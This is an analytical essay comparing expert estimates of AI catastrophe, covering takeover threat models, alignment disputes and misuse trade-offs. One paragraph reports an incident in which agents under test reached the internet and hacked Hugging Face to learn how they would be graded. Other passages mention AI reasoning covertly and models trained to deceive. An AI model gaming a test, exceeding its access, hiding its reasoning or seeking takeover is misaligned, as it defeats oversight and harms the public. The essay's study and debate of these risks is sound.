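News coverage compared Hubinger's estimate with figures that cover a much wider range of outcomes. Nolan described the 10% from AI Impacts' 2022 question about loss of control as close to Hubinger's figure, but that question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment. A researcher who answered 10% might give only 1% to the event Hubinger described. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed Hubinger with Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, and explained "doom" as a catch-all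 term that includes bad actors turning powerful AI into a weapon.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, usually appears in such lists at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes this estimate as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Neither phrase specifies extinction or misalignment. A devastating war with AI weapons would fit both, so Amodei could agree with Hubinger or put the chance of extinction at 1% without contradicting either statement.

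Reports about Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, differ on his estimate and on which outcomes it covers. Axios reported his 10–20% as the chance of human extinction. Another Axios article that week, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gave the same range as his P(doom), which it said could also mean the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives his figure as 50%. It says Wikipedia's list of P(doom) estimates is about extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but the Wikipedia definition in its footnote covers any existentially catastrophic outcome of AI. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

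Musk's estimate is about 20% in Axios and 10–30% in Grey and Segerie's list. Neither source gives the wording behind his percentages, so it is unknown whether they include misuse. He has also called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", but that statement has no number.

The table puts these figures with some from earlier sections, roughly in order from narrower to broader events.

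| Person | Estimate | Event | Period | Is misuse included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Unstated; the context suggests misalignment |
| Reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2.6% | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | No end date | No; about 8% separately |
| Shlegeris | 35% | AI takeover | Next ten years | No |
| Christiano (2023) | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | Yes |
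| Duvenaud | 70–80% | Almost everything he values is destroyed | By 2100 | Not excluded |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | Unstated | Not excluded |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Unstated | Unknown |
| Hinton | 10–20%; also 50% | Extinction or "doom", depending on the source | Unstated | Unknown |
| Musk | About 20%; also 10–30% | "Doom" | Unstated | Unknown |

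Ranking these people by their percentages would show little about who is most worried. Duvenaud's 70% is several times Hubinger's minimum, but it covers far more outcomes and a much longer period. Hubinger might also say 70% if he were estimating the same outcomes over the same period.

Giving a range is one way to handle an estimate with an unclear scope. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is often a poor way to express AI risk because the uncertainty comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness. It gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on up to three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Similarly, Amodei's 10–25% for a civilisation-scale catastrophe implies only that his probability of extinction should be no higher than 25%, if he counts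 extinction as such a catastrophe and both estimates cover the same period.

Even so, some estimates of different scope show a real disagreement. Hubinger puts the probability of everyone dying within ten years at more than 10%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 5% probability, even assuming rapid AI progress, to an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's event is narrower and has an earlier deadline, yet his probability is more than twice as high. If both estimates are meant literally, matching the definitions would widen the gap.

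## Disagreements that remain once definitions match

Two people who give different probabilities can agree on the cause, outcome, period and conditions, then compare their estimates again. Any remaining gap comes from different beliefs about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute found such a gap between its concerned experts, who gave 20%, and its sceptics, who gave 0.12%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are close to certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone, while the blogger who reviewed their book puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Both estimates concern AI with aims that nobody intended, and neither has an end date. The reviewer counts a slightly broader set of outcomes, including futures in which people survive but have no power, so leaving those out would lower the reviewer's number and widen the gap.

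The conditions differ more. Yudkowsky and Soares describe what happens *if* somebody builds superintelligence, but the 2.6% allows for a 10% chance that nobody does. Without that step, the reviewer's other probabilities give

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.029

or 2.9%. The 0.4 is the chance that people fail to shut AI down after a near miss. If they did shut it down, perhaps nobody would have built superintelligence in the book's sense, so that step should arguably go too. The result is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. Matching the conditions nearly triples the reviewer's estimate, but 7% is still nowhere near certainty. This dispute is real.

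### Yudkowsky and Soares against their reviewer

The reviewer's steps also show where the gap comes from. The last column gives the effect of deciding that a safeguard has no chance of working.

| What could prevent the catastrophe | Reviewer's probability | Without it, the risk multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly today's training methods are enough | 70% | 3.3 |
| More sophisticated methods solve the problem | 70% | 3.3 |
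| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 2.5 |
| AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 1.25 |

Removing all four steps raises the risk from 2.9% to 100%. Removing the two alignment steps multiplies it by about 11 and removing the other two multiplies it by about 3, so most of the disagreement is about alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training controls what an AI does in training but not why it does it. They imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might have come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, any of which would lead it to paint the barn. If it became much smarter, it could find better ways to satisfy those preferences, which might not involve barns. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who want many other things.

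The reviewer answers that evolution couldn't plan ahead, but developers can train an AI in many environments to try to make it friendly in new ones, and can punish attempts to gain power more heavily than anything else. The reviewer also expects that if ordinary training produced AI that wanted to take over, today's models would already be considering it in their written reasoning, where people could see it, and had seen no sign of this. That is reasonable evidence about current models, but the barn example is about what happens when a system becomes able to do things it couldn't do in training.

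The same problem arises with more sophisticated methods. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hard engineering problems usually need trial and error, and that space probes sometimes fail because engineers can't practise on the real mission. Developers can experiment on weak AI, but the methods that work there may fail on a system strong enough to take over. The reviewer thinks much of what they learn will carry over to stronger systems, especially if they can inspect a system's internals and get help from somewhat weaker AI. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous. The reviewer sees no reason why the threshold for solving alignment should coincide with the threshold for being dangerous, and thinks people could check the AI's work.

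Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, is less hopeful about any one method. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises an interview in which Christiano said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He expects better grading of AI systems' work to help for the next few generations of models, and hopes that AI will find a fuller solution after that. This is compatible with the reviewer's 70%. Three independent approaches with a 40% chance each would give

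1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

or a 78% chance that at least one works. If they would all fail for the same reason, three approaches are no better than one, and the chance stays at 40%. Yudkowsky and Soares offer such a reason, since nobody can safely test any of these methods on the kind of system that matters.

Despite their different estimates, both sides think there may be warning signs before an AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any such signs to come from "a much dumber AI", because a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. People might then respond to the wrong danger. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon, for example, governments might restrict private development while the leading companies carried on. The reviewer thinks earlier, less capable systems would make clumsy attempts, and expects at least one disaster worse than Chernobyl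 before any AI could take over the world. Chernobyl led countries to close nuclear plants, and the reviewer thinks people would abandon AI after it had visibly killed millions.

There were some smaller warnings in 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the most prominent case, in which hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing got access to the internet. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test would grade them. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries, and AI development continued.

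This fits both accounts. The reviewer had expected minor incidents to pass without a shutdown, and the 60% depends on something far worse. But people disagree about what the incident was a warning of. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to both words. They argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour rather than management's decisions risk building the company's defence for it. Investigators who took this view might well hold OpenAI responsible without concluding that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider that the wrong lesson.

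### Optimism without probabilities

Some optimists give no number to compare. In 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations needed time to adapt. They decline to estimate probabilities of catastrophe because they know of no similar past events or precise models to base them on. Any comparison with their view therefore has to use their claims about each kind of risk.

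They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as systems that shut down safely when they fail, to handle *accidents*. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid accidents, and regulation can fill the gaps. *Arms races*, in which competitors release AI without enough oversight, are also an old problem. American meatpackers and steamboat companies once cut corners on safety, until regulators made them bear the cost. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done better than the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence. They give social media as a counterexample, because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a harm than that a car did.

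On *misuse*, they think the popular defence of training models to refuse harmful requests will never work well, because a model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters or in checks on people who order the materials for biological weapons. They also argue that bioterrorism is no more an "AI risk" than it is an internet risk. This is partly a choice of scope. If AI made a catastrophic attack more likely, a forecaster who followed their usage could leave the attack out of an estimate of AI catastrophe, while one who counted misuse would include it.

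"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of these risks. It argues that a robot that stole paper clips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would fail long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. It treats deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help. By "speculative" the paper means that the true risk may be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. Its example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question.

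A speculative risk can still be large. Someone who is 80% sure that the risk is zero, and would otherwise put it at 50%, has an overall estimate of 10%. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting such risks apart and then giving them low priority. That objection is good unless research on them is likely to finish before the danger arrives. Astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid's path, but nobody knows how long there is to study misalignment.

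Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute is much more optimistic about some categories of risk than others. They think inequality, mass surveillance, concentrated power and support for authoritarian rule are serious dangers of normal AI, though unlikely to be existential. They leave out military AI, which excludes robot armies and most war scenarios. They are optimistic about avoiding existential catastrophe from civilian AI, but a survey with a lower threshold for harm might well count them among the worried.

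Their optimism about accidents, arms races and misalignment also rests on shared assumptions, mainly that AI will spread slowly through the economy and that people will stay in control of it. If those assumptions failed, all three risks would rise. Two predictions test the assumptions. The first is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, and the second is that it will not do meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that these predictions have failed or soon will.

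Later statements clarify the conditions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) explains why it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes explosive. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, a possibility he takes seriously but isn't very worried about. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announces a research group that will measure progress towards self-improvement. It calls for a broad set of defences in which alignment is only one part, and describes resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected.

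With that condition stated, part of the conflict with Yudkowsky and Soares disappears. Both sides could be right, because one describes a world without a sudden jump to superintelligence and the other describes what follows if somebody builds superintelligence. They still disagree about whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect, and about whether people could control a very capable AI that they had failed to align.

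### Why progress on alignment can raise the share of misuse

Alignment techniques also link the categories. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, perhaps often impossible, without some alignment, because a dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that ignores instructions. Their examples of alignment techniques include training from feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. They also include representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity to make it more honest, for instance. Developers with bad intentions could use the same techniques to make a model more deceptive or more loyal to themselves.

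The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whom an AI obeys and for how long. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish an AI whose goals match people's goals today from one whose goals keep matching as people's goals change. The second kind is safer against AI takeover because its operators can correct it, but it is also more useful to a thief or usurper, who can change its goals in the same way.

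Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of takeover by misaligned AI at 10% and the risk of catastrophic misuse at 4%, with no overlap. Then researchers develop a technique that makes AI follow instructions reliably. The forecaster lowers takeover to 2% but raises misuse to 7%, because people with bad intentions can use the technique too. The total falls from 14% to 9%, while misuse's share of it rises from 29% to 78%. Most of that rise comes from the lower takeover risk, since misuse's share would have reached 67% even if its risk had stayed at 4%. A rising share therefore doesn't prove that alignment made catastrophic misuse more likely.

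The main objection is that better safeguards can lower the risks of both misuse and takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung largely accept this for regulation and other social measures. Independent checks before release and clear liability for harm, for example, should reduce both risks. Among technical methods, they favour work on robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds stronger computer security and better-protected infrastructure, which would help against both human and AI attackers.

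The objection limits the trade-off but doesn't remove it. Publishing a model's weights helps independent researchers study it and keeps a few companies from monopolising powerful AI. It also lets anyone remove the safety training, and nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be misaligned. The trade-off is strongest for techniques that make AI obey its operators more closely and for decisions about who may have access to AI. Forecasters who become more optimistic about alignment should identify which kind of progress persuaded them before they change their estimate of misuse.

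### The same total with opposite policies

Forecasters who attribute the same total to different causes may want opposite policies. In an invented example, two forecasters both put the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. One gives 17 percentage points to takeover by misaligned AI and 3 to a permanent human dictatorship. The other gives 3 to takeover and 17 to dictatorship. They agree about what three policies would do:

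- A single secret government project would end the race between companies. It would halve the risk of takeover and double the risk of dictatorship.
- Open release of the most powerful models would raise the risk of takeover by half and halve the risk of dictatorship.
- Mandatory outside audits would cut both risks by a fifth.

| Policy | Total risk for the forecaster who fears takeover | Total risk for the forecaster who fears dictatorship |
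|---|---|---|
| No change | 20% | 20% |
| Single government project | 14.5% | 35.5% |
| Open release | 27% | 13% |
| Outside audits | 16% | 16% |

Both could sign a statement that AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that governments must act, but they would then campaign against each other, because each one's favourite policy greatly raises the other's estimate of the total risk. Neither would choose the audits first, but they are the only one of the three policies that both prefer to doing nothing.

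Narayanan and Kapoor see the same conflict in policy. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that defending against superintelligence means concentrating control over AI, while defending against people who abuse AI means spreading power more widely. They don't expect a compromise to work, and recommend starting with measures that help in either case, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. A legislator who knows only that two experts both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% can't tell whether they would support the same bill.

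### Facts and values

Three disputes would remain even if every forecaster used the same definitions. One is a factual dispute about how difficult alignment is. Useful evidence would include whether safety training that works on one generation of models still works on a much more capable one, and whether inspectors can find hidden aims that other researchers have planted. The reviewer has said that AI considering takeover in its written reasoning should count against optimism. The absence of such reasoning will be less reassuring if AI systems learn to reason covertly, which Kapoor and Narayanan say many people in AI safety expect. Experiments are less likely to persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, because they doubt that results from weak systems apply to strong ones. A well-tested theory of why a method should keep working as AI improves would persuade them more than another successful trial.

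Whether aligned AI would warn and protect its users is also mostly a factual question, once people agree on what "aligned" means. Davidson and Kulveit found that they had used the word differently, and they still disagreed after clearing that up. Researchers could place AI assistants in a simulated company or government whose members slowly lose influence, and test whether the assistants warn them without being asked. They would also need to test whether people act on the warning, and whether the AI helps when that would cost its developer money. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that companies have an incentive to build AI that favours their own interests, and want companies to document how they balance those interests against those of users and the public. Such records would show whom an assistant is supposed to protect. A simulation of a few weeks would reveal little about pressures that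 build up over decades, so this evidence will probably stay weaker than the evidence on alignment.

People may disagree about whether a future run by AI is a catastrophe if humans survive, and that disagreement is mainly about values. Facts also matter, such as how well people would live, whether they could take back control, and whether the AI systems would have experiences of their own. But two people could agree on all of these and still disagree about whether humanity had lost something essential. Forecasters can keep this dispute out of their probabilities by describing the outcome instead of calling it doom. If a forecaster reports a 5% chance of extinction and a separate 30% chance that AI governs a world of comfortable, powerless people, some readers will see a 35% risk of catastrophe and others a 5% risk.
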